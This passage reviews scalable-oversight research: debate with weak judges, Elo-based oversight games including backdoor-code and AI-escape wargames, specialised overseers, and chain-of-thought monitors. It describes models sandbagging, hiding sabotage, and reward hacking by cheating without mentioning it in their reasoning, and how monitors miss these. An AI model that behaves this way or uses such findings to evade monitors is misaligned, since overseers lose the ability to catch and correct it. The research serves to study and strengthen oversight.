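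Another concern is that the models had probably seen people discuss many of the test tasks during pre-training. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out because no text demonstrates it. An experiment with an image model pre-trained without labels partly addresses this concern. An older model with 56.6% accuracy supplied the labels, and the student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The student recovered about 42% of the gap (a PGR of 0.42), so the effect does not depend entirely on having seen the answers before.

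Their wider plan also assumes that a pre-trained model has no long-term goals and is not trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive student could answer well where it expected the overseer to know the correct answers, and differently elsewhere.

They see training on weak labels as a complement to checking, not a replacement for it. Checking can improve the labels, for instance if the overseer judges each question after hearing two AI systems debate it. Training could then extend those judgements to questions that nobody has time to debate. Afterwards, developers could test the student by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by examining its internal workings.

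An overseer could also ask the student to point to any flaw it reports, but if it reports none, she has to trust that its training worked.

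## Experiments with weak judges of AI debates

Theorems about debate assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people and weaker language models judge debates, using questions whose answers the researchers know. Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge did not have. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but reasoned less well, some experiments found sizeable gains and others found none.

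Researchers usually compare debate with two simpler arrangements. The judge either answers alone or, in what they call consultancy, hears a single adviser argue for one answer.

### People with one unreliable adviser

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered exam questions and questions about stories they had five minutes to skim. They could consult a single error-prone assistant, and nobody argued against it.

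| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants learned to trust the assistant on historical facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also tested its consistency by asking about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between. With the stories, they asked it for a quote that contained the answer and checked the quote against the text.

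Being able to check quotes may have helped people judge how far to trust their own answers. With the assistant, their average confidence on the story questions rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%. On the exam questions it rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy of 75%. But when the group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was still wrong on about 16 of 84 exam questions and about 11 of 89 story questions. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check.

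The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for an overseer of a superhuman system. Participants seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### Judges who cannot see the text

Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story must decide whether its captain knew before sailing that her ship was damaged. One debater says she had no idea, and the other quotes a line in which she orders extra pumps the night before she sails. The quote gives the judge information they lacked.

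*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this arrangement with human-written debates about hard reading-comprehension questions. Judges saw only the arguments and the short quotes that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges chose the correct answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

The reasons for the judges' mistakes also favour debate. In debates between people, 46% of the errors came from a mistake by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater would be less likely to make. With a single human adviser, 52% of the errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would probably do better. Michael and colleagues also tried AI systems in both roles, and these were less skilled than the people. Judges were more accurate in debates between people than in debates between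 AI systems, but less accurate with a human adviser than with an AI adviser. This suggests that debate could become a better method of oversight as the debaters improve. But a comparison between people and the AI systems of 2023 is weak evidence about debaters that are better than people.

Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate and again hid the passage from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimizing the debaters to be persuasive helped the judges further. So more persuasive debaters left the judges better informed, at least when the debaters could quote a text.

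Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over a single adviser shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

A quote from a story helps the judge because the judge already knows how to read a story. A quoted line of code would help much less if the judge couldn't read code. The hidden-text results therefore probably apply to an overseer who doesn't have time to read an agent's million-line log but would understand any line she saw, provided she can confirm that the line is in the log. They are weak evidence about an overseer who could read the whole log and still not understand what the agent was doing.

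### Judges who see everything but reason less well

Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied judges' lack of skill more directly by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions that involve images. On these tasks, debate improved the judge's accuracy over a single adviser by less than it had when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

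Comparing debate with a single adviser can also make debate look more effective than it is. In many experiments, the researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend, even if the adviser would never have chosen it. An adviser that has to defend false answers gives poor advice, which lowers the standard that debate has to beat.

Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap by letting the judge see the whole problem and the proposed solution. A strong model, called the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they also ran the experiment without the critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

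Their measure, macro-F1, stops a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. F1 is calculated separately for correct and incorrect solutions. It combines the share of solutions in a category that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it assigns a solution to that category. This judge's F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41.

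| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
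| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain this pattern. In each of the first two pairs, the debater's solve rate was about nine percentage points higher than the judge's, but only the first pair benefited.

Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs that benefited from debate differed from the rest in two ways: the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The critic might, for example, give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could check this by tracing what the program does with it.

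In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Once a critic had spoken, the share of cases in which these judges verified anything themselves also fell by tens of percentage points, and they reported the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. Both differences appeared in both pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

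Where the critic helped, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by between 7 and 10 percentage points, while the judge wrongly rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful if the verdicts are used to train the proposer, because approving an incorrect solution rewards flawed reasoning.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the judge could read one critique instead of a whole debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers check in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. This is sensible, but the first check requires problems with known answers, and its result might not hold for harder problems whose answers are unknown.

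Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes made up problems. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticize. Whether oversight gets easier as models improve depends partly on which of these effects is stronger.

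Deliberate sabotage is a harder test. Auditing Sabotage Bench is a set of research codebases, some of them subtly sabotaged, and people are poor at telling which. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate gave a model judge little or no advantage over judging alone. Sending out many agents in parallel, each looking for one narrowly defined kind of sabotage, worked better. The judge became about nine percentage points more likely to rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one, but a difference of that size could be noise. The work is unfinished, so it is too early to conclude that debate can't help detect sabotage.

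A critic's objection helps a less skilled judge only if the judge can test it. If she can't see the program, she can't try the input that supposedly breaks it, so she has to decide whom to believe. The gains in programming and puzzles therefore carry over to judges who lack information only when the critic can also show them evidence they can trust.

### People judging claims outside their field

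Carro and colleagues tested people who had no expertise and no source to consult. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. In one pair, the true claim is that American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false claim is that it focused on exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false claim.

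Each judge chose a claim, read a debate about it and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most about 600 words. The researchers aimed to have about half of the judges start with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one.

| What the judges received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
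| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

If debate made no difference, a gain as large as the one in the first row would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The single adviser argued for the false claim as often as for the true one, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. Actual accuracy with the single adviser was close to that.

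Debate helped these judges but left them far from reliable. After a debate, they still chose the false claim more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options. The debate group also started about ten points behind the group with a single adviser and finished only about nine points ahead, so its 16-point rise probably overstates the advantage of debate over one adviser.

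Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit transfers to related claims, for example from the question about policy to one about an aircraft accident in 2000. Accuracy rose by eight points, but their statistical test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of transfer.

Debate helped model judges less than human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop may have been due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain. However, the researchers also used several ways to give models a false starting belief, and in most settings debate brought no gain comparable to the gain for human judges.

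A debater that learns a judge's habits can exploit them, and other researchers had suggested juries as a defence. With human judges, weighted voting gave the best result of any method in the study. No way of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy, even as the number of judges grew. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite effect, so an overseer using a jury should probably avoid filling it with copies of one model.

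Nobody had trained the debaters in this study to deceive. The researchers assigned each one a side and required it to argue that side consistently, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started to agree with each other. A model with its own reasons to mislead the judge might argue the false side better.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether oversight can work

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI safety via debate, argued for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky began with the view that "superalignment", or aligning AI far more capable than people, is roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement. They then discussed scalable oversight,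 among other subjects, in depth.

Experiments with judges provide little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's opening claim. Even if people could judge debates perfectly, companies and governments would still have to adopt the method in time and pay for it. A failed experiment wouldn't confirm the claim either, since an institution could try a different method.

Irving disagrees even though he said in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale. He said AI companies plan for models to help supervise themselves as they become stronger. He thinks this could work, but most of the encouraging evidence comes from models that are still below human level in many ways, and he expects conditions to change once people can no longer follow what a model is doing.

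One of his reasons is that a model trained against a judge of fixed strength learns to beat that judge rather than to do the task well. He compares this to the board game Go, where a program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns moves that work against that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a strong amateur, noticed that his own play got worse when he played too many weak opponents.

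The experiments that Carro and colleagues review give this argument some support. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, which improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Other results are more encouraging. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate after debaters trained by arguing against themselves. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on another model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A weak judge can therefore improve a stronger model for a while, but Irving worries about what happens if the training continues for long enough.

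He also thinks current debates are too short to reveal much about superintelligent debaters. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, whereas models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. This may be why rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. If the models were unable to use them, better debaters could still benefit from longer debates. Another possible explanation is that a judge needs only one good critique on problems of that kind.

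His other main concern is obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano encountered with human judges. He thinks any method in which models supervise one another might have the same problem once people can no longer supervise reliably. A debate of six short turns leaves little room for such an argument, so good results in short debates offer little reassurance.

Irving expects that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He suggests that during a temporary pause in development, companies might be able to accept a method that makes their work two to ten times slower, but that they would find it hard to choose one while racing each other.

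## Oversight games that measure success against the capability gap

Most experiments with AI debate pair a few judges with a few debaters, so they give little idea of how quickly judges fail as debaters get stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this with four games, played by up to 14 language models, in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade oversight. The paper estimates that when the overseen model is far more capable, the overseer succeeds about half the time in debate, which is no better than guessing, and less than 14% of the time in the other games. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the models tested. The method is more useful than the numbers, because it separates an overseer's skill at overseeing from its general capability.

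### Ratings

The study borrows its measure from chess. In the Elo system, a player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. If the overseer's rating is G and the overseen model's is H, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

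Each model's general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. In each game a model also has two task ratings, one as overseer and one as the overseen model. Engels and colleagues calculated these from the win rates between all pairs of models. A model's two task ratings can differ a lot, since it may be good at catching cheating but poor at cheating.

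They expected task ratings to follow a curve with two plateaus. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler. Above some level of general capability, g₁, the task rating starts to rise. Above a higher level, g₂, more capability no longer helps, just as two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw. Between the plateaus, the task rating is

E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where g is the general rating, E₁ is the height of the lower plateau and α is the slope. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general rating gains 50 points in the game.

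To test the curve, they used a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The trick is to leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16, because whatever your opponent then adds, you can add enough to make five. Each model wrote a program to play the game. The ratings showed both plateaus, with the upper one starting where models discovered the trick, although some of the weaker models did not fit the curve well.

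### The four games

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's rating as general capability rises | Overseen model's rating as general capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify the secret killer among them and vote the killer out | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Stays about level |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program | Rises slowly | Rises faster, from a lower start |
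| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Rises | Stays about level |

The debate result is encouraging because judges improved with capability while debaters became no harder to judge. This pattern held on three of the four question sets, and on the fourth, neither side's rating changed much.

In the backdoor code game, extra capability helped the overseen models more because it let them write more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models, so the rising rating reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding things. The game also overstates the overseer's success because its rules don't penalize false alarms, and an overseer that called every program suspicious would never lose.

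In all four games, the overseer's disadvantage is in general capability, which mixes knowledge with skill. The study doesn't vary how much computation either side may use. In the backdoor code game, the overseen model gets up to five attempts to produce a working backdoor, and the overseer gives five separate verdicts on the result and uses the majority verdict. An overseer that could run the program on thousands of inputs might do much better.

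### A chain of overseers

If a trusted model is too weak to check a very capable one directly, it could check a slightly stronger model, which could then check a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each check is easier than checking the target directly because the capability gap is smaller, but every check has to succeed.

Suppose the first overseer has a general rating of 1,000 and the target model has 1,500, so the general gap is 500. In the game they play, the target's rating is 300 points higher than the first overseer's, so the task gap is 300. Both slopes are 1, so each point of general rating adds one point of task rating in either role.

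If the first overseer checks the target directly, it is 300 points behind and succeeds 15.1% of the time.

A model halfway between them, with a general rating of 1,250, can be added as an intermediate step. As the overseen model, it is rated 250 points lower than the target, so the first overseer is only 50 points behind it and succeeds 42.9% of the time. The halfway model then oversees the target. As an overseer, it is rated 250 points higher than the first overseer, so it is also 50 points behind the target and has the same 42.9% chance of success. The chance that both checks succeed is 0.429 × 0.429, or 18.4%.

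| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 150 points ahead | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Two steps are best here. With n steps, the overseer at each step is behind by

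300 − 500 + 500/n

points. As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the overseer's lead approaches 200 points. A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of success, so no check in this chain can be more reliable than that, however small the steps are. Every further step multiplies the total by another number below 0.76.

The 200 points are the overseer's advantage over a model of the same general capability. When both slopes are 1, this advantage equals the general gap minus the task gap, and it largely determines whether a chain is worth building.

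If the advantage is zero, a single step is always best. For example, when the general gap and the task gap are both 500, a single step succeeds 5.3% of the time and a two-step chain succeeds 3.7% of the time.

Suppose the overseer has an advantage of 1,000 points, so that a general gap of 1,500 becomes a task gap of 500. A direct check again succeeds only 5.3% of the time, but a chain of nine steps succeeds 93% of the time. In games that favour the overseer this heavily, the best number of steps is close to the general gap times ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

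A 93% chance of success is still poor by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that American rules for nuclear reactors aim for less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Under the Elo formula, an overseer would need a 1,600-point lead to fail only once in 10,000 checks. If developers repeated the process for each new generation of models, with a 7% chance of permanently losing control each time, they would more likely than not lose it within ten generations.

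### Predictions for a gap of 400 points

When one chatbot is 400 points ahead of another in general rating, people prefer its replies about 91% of the time. For a gap of this size, Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their four games to calculate how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps:

- debate: 51.7%
- Mafia: 13.5%
- backdoor code: 10.0%
- wargames: 9.4%

The figure for debate is not really better than the others, because a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin, while random play would almost never win the other games. The predicted success rates fall further as the gap grows.

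The best number of oversight steps depends on whether overseers or the models they oversee improve faster as capability rises. In Mafia, debate and wargames, overseers improve faster, so more steps help as the gap grows. In backdoor code, the overseen models start lower but improve faster. Two steps are best there for a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best for larger ones, because the overseer is at a disadvantage at high levels of capability.

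The models in the study had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. The predictions extend straight lines beyond that range and assume that neither side reaches a plateau, although plateaus occurred in the counting game. The real success rates will be lower than predicted if overseers stop improving first, and higher if the overseen models do.

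The models are also old. Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. They prompted the overseen models to misbehave, so a model trained to evade oversight might be much better at it.

The games are much simpler than the situations they stand for. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests, and people often found them obvious, while a real attacker could spread one across several files. In wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, but a model that can describe a clever escape may not be able to carry one out.

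Chat ratings are also a questionable measure of capability. They record which replies people like, so a model can gain points by being friendlier or better organized without getting better at finding a backdoor. This could distort every slope in the study.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. In the example with two steps, each check succeeds 42.9% of the time. If the overseers have the same blind spots, the two checks might nearly always succeed or fail together, and the chain would then succeed almost 43% of the time instead of 18.4%. But if the first check tends to succeed when the second fails, the chain could succeed much less than 18.4% of the time. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their data can't show which case is more realistic.

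All of these games also leave out a step needed to link them in a chain. An overseer wins the backdoor code game by catching the other model planting a backdoor, but a chain needs that model to become a trustworthy overseer itself. Someone would have to retrain it and confirm that the retraining worked.

The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the arithmetic applies more generally. If the steps in a chain of overseers are roughly independent, the chain is useful only when an overseer has a large advantage over models of its own level.

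### Specialised overseers

The Elo formula uses only task ratings. An overseer 300 points behind succeeds 15.1% of the time, but if training for that one task adds 600 points to its rating, it succeeds 84.9% of the time, even if it is no better at anything else. Smaller improvements also help in a chain. In the earlier example with a general gap of 500, giving every overseer an extra 300 points raises the best chance of success from 18.4% to 66.3%, and the best number of steps is now three.

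Engels and colleagues didn't train any specialists, but others have. *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* (2026), an essay from the research non-profit Transluce, argues that developers can make a model superhuman at oversight without making it superhuman in general. In one example, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to describe what makes a neuron in a neural network fire. It did this better than GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times as large.

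To score a description, the researchers had another model use it to predict when the neuron would fire, then compared the prediction with the neuron's real activity. A reader asked whether the small model had just learned to get high scores from its grader. The reply was that some of this was probably happening, but that descriptions with higher scores also looked better when the researchers checked a sample by hand.

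The essay's main reason for optimism is that many oversight tasks are hard to do but easy to check. Finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take a long search, but confirming that the assistant has done so is much easier. Developers can therefore produce large amounts of training data automatically. In any search for flaws, though, finding none is much weaker evidence that a system is safe than finding one is that it is unsafe.

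Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, published in July 2026, proposes a more general overseer, an assistant that would answer questions about another AI model, such as whether it has a hidden objective. The assistant would turn each question into a short computer program that tests the model, then propose inputs for the program. A person could run the program and look at the results.

For example, a user might ask when a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. The program generates 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each one to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another AI model rates every reply from 0 to 10. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The assistant has to say which kinds of task would produce this result.

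To train the assistant, Transluce plans to run about 100,000 such programs on about 10,000 inputs each, producing a billion examples. The assistant would learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. For instance, it would have to predict what kind of task a model was doing, given that the model did worse when it saw the label. The developers would start with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and move up to about 100 billion if the results justified it. Later stages would train the assistant to search for rare behaviour and answer questions in ordinary language.

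According to the plan, this training data can never be wrong, because running a program shows its actual output. The output will be correct, but people can still misinterpret it. In the sandbagging example, the ratings come from a fairly small language model, which might miss a subtle drop in quality. The model under test might also recognize the unlabeled tasks as a test and do badly on both those and the labeled ones. In either case, the program can correctly report no difference even though the model was sandbagging. As with formal statements in mathematics, a person still has to judge whether the program tests the right thing. Transluce intends to have people rate the assistant's programs and explanations.

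The July plan contained no results for the assistant, but some followed within weeks. Transluce's *Research* page lists an August report on getting a model to produce an exact piece of text, and a November one on predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the plan, presented initial results in a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026). Transluce had trained assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and measured how performance changes with scale on hard tasks, including finding inputs that make a model behave in a particular way. All of these tasks are narrower than the goal of answering any question a user might ask about a model. The largest assistant is more than 100 times the size of the specialist that beat GPT-4, so it is still unclear whether a good general overseer can be small.

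Activation oracles are specialist language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested publicly available ones on safety tasks unlike those in their training. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when pressed for details, they confidently made things up. In many apparent successes, the oracle had only worked out the text near the activation and paraphrased it, without detecting anything deeper about the model's state. An overseer who can't already check such answers could easily mistake them for insight.

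The overseen system can specialise as well. A reader of the Transluce essay objected that a model might, as it became more capable, learn to deceive even an overseer that was superhuman at grading its work. Using the overseer only for occasional audits would give the model fewer chances to learn the overseer's weaknesses, but developers could then no longer use the overseer's verdicts in training.

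## Monitors that read a stronger model's reasoning

A specialised overseer has to work out what a model is doing from its behaviour or its internal numbers. Many models also write a chain of thought, text in which they reason before they answer or act, and this evidence is much easier to use. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a "unique opportunity" for AI safety, but warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

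A monitor can follow the reasoning of a more capable model if that model has to reason in writing. If the model can reason without writing, even a much larger monitor can miss what it is doing. By late 2026, the strongest models could do far more without writing than earlier models could.

### When a model has to write in order to think

Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,827 × 6,193. Someone looking over their shoulder would see none of the mental calculation but could follow every line of the written one, even if she was worse at arithmetic than they were.

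A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to output something. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there, which makes the text part of the calculation. The text also lets a reader extract information that would otherwise stay in the model's internal numbers, and it breaks a hard problem into small steps that a weaker reader may be able to check.

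*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested whether models depend on the reasoning they write out. The models had to track four letters in four boxes through a list of instructions, each of which swapped the contents of two boxes. If the boxes start as ABCD and the instructions swap boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4, a model that writes out each step should produce BACD, BCAD, BCDA and ACDB.

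Xin changed one of the lines and let the model continue. For example, the second line might read DCAB instead of BCAD. A model that relies on its text will continue with DCBA and answer ACBD, while a model that has kept track of the boxes internally can ignore the altered line and still answer ACDB.

The study covered 25 openly available models and lists of 2 to 24 swaps. These results are for one family, Qwen3. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time, because four letters have 24 possible orders.

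| Parameters | Right without writing, two swaps | Right without writing, four or more swaps | Answer follows the altered line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 5% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 58% | 4% | almost 100% |

No model in the study could handle four swaps without writing out its steps, and the larger models almost always followed the written steps. Smaller models followed them less often, partly because they often lost track of the boxes regardless of the text. But the trend remained when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the change. The smallest Qwen3 model in the table then followed the altered line 44% of the time, far less often than the largest.

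Earlier research, which Xin reviews, often found that larger models depend less on their written reasoning. The results for two swaps suggest this is because larger models can solve more of these short problems internally, so they don't need the text. How much a model relies on its text therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model.

This was one artificial task, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An answer that follows an altered line also doesn't prove that the model does all of its reasoning in the text. The model could track the boxes in writing while working on something else internally.

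Reasoning text can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) gave hints to two small models and had a monitor judge from their reasoning whether the hints had affected their answers. To score the reasoning, they multiplied how often the monitor caught a real influence by how often it correctly reported none. This score did not reliably improve as the models got better at their tasks, and it was lower on harder problems.

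Xin measured whether the answer depends on the text, while Xiong and colleagues measured whether the text reveals what influenced the answer, so their results don't contradict each other. A monitor needs both properties. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists all the requirements. The text must exist, be necessary for complex reasoning, be readable by people, and match what the model computed. The monitor must then catch harmful behaviour in the text, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone.

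### Larger monitors, stronger cheats

If a monitor misses something, an obvious remedy is to use a larger one. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, tried this on models that had learned to cheat without mentioning it. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They deliberately left loopholes:

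| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands in front of the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number earns the reward |
| Programming | The prompt contains a solution, with an instruction not to use it and to admit any cheating | Any program containing the word "else" earns the reward |

The researchers trained each model until it earned more reward than a counterpart that had learned the same task without a loophole. They then identified which answers were cheats. For loopholes in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. For loopholes in the scoring, they rescored the answers with the loophole closed.

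In one question, a horse on a chessboard earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square and loses one carrot for every move. The number in front of the question was 0. The cheating model calculated a profit of two carrots, wrote that it should check whether this was possible, and concluded that the most the horse could earn was 0. To a reader, the model appears to be correcting its own mistake.

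The scoring loophole in mathematics could leave even less for a monitor to see. In one case the model reached 22, as it might have done without the loophole, and then answered −22.

The monitors were language models told to look for gaps in the logic, suspicious shortcuts and the use of outside information. Wang and colleagues compared monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight mathematics models that cheated. Larger monitors did better in every case, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters brought little improvement. More capable cheating models were harder to catch.

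The largest monitor was much bigger than any of the models whose reasoning it read. It had difficulty detecting cheating in mathematics because it relied mostly on finding logical errors. More capable models write better reasoning, so their cheating looked more like honest work.

The monitor did better when cheating took some effort. In another test, the researchers replaced a plain hint, such as 12, with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3, and made the calculation harder in stages. The 72-billion-parameter monitor failed to catch the model using a plain hint, but could catch it using the harder hints, which the model had to work out in its text. As with the box swaps, the text was informative when the model needed it to reach the answer.

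### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues also tested a way to detect cheating without reading the model's reasoning. They reasoned that a loophole is usually easier to exploit than the task is to solve, so a cheating model should be able to earn the reward early. They cut the reasoning off at various points, forced the model to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer would have earned the reward. In mathematics they took five answers at each point.

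Suppose an honest model and a cheating model both write a page of reasoning and both end up with the reward. The results might look like this:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Honest model: forced answers that earn the reward | Cheating model: forced answers that earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 40% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60% | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 80% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
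| 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average | 36% | 96% |

The average is a simplified version of their score, which is the area under a curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept. They counted any score above the same model's average score before reinforcement learning began as cheating.

This exposes the minus-sign trick. The complete reasoning looks normal, but when the researchers interrupted a cheating model early, it was already giving negative answers.

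They compared the methods by F1, which penalises both missed cheats and false accusations. Cutting the reasoning short beat the 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in programming. In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, the method came close to a perfect F1 of 1 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, the method scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

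The method can also help find an unknown loophole. In one experiment, about a quarter of the problems had the answer placed in front of them. The researchers sorted the responses into two groups by score and showed both groups to a language model, which noticed those numbers. When they sorted the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the loophole.

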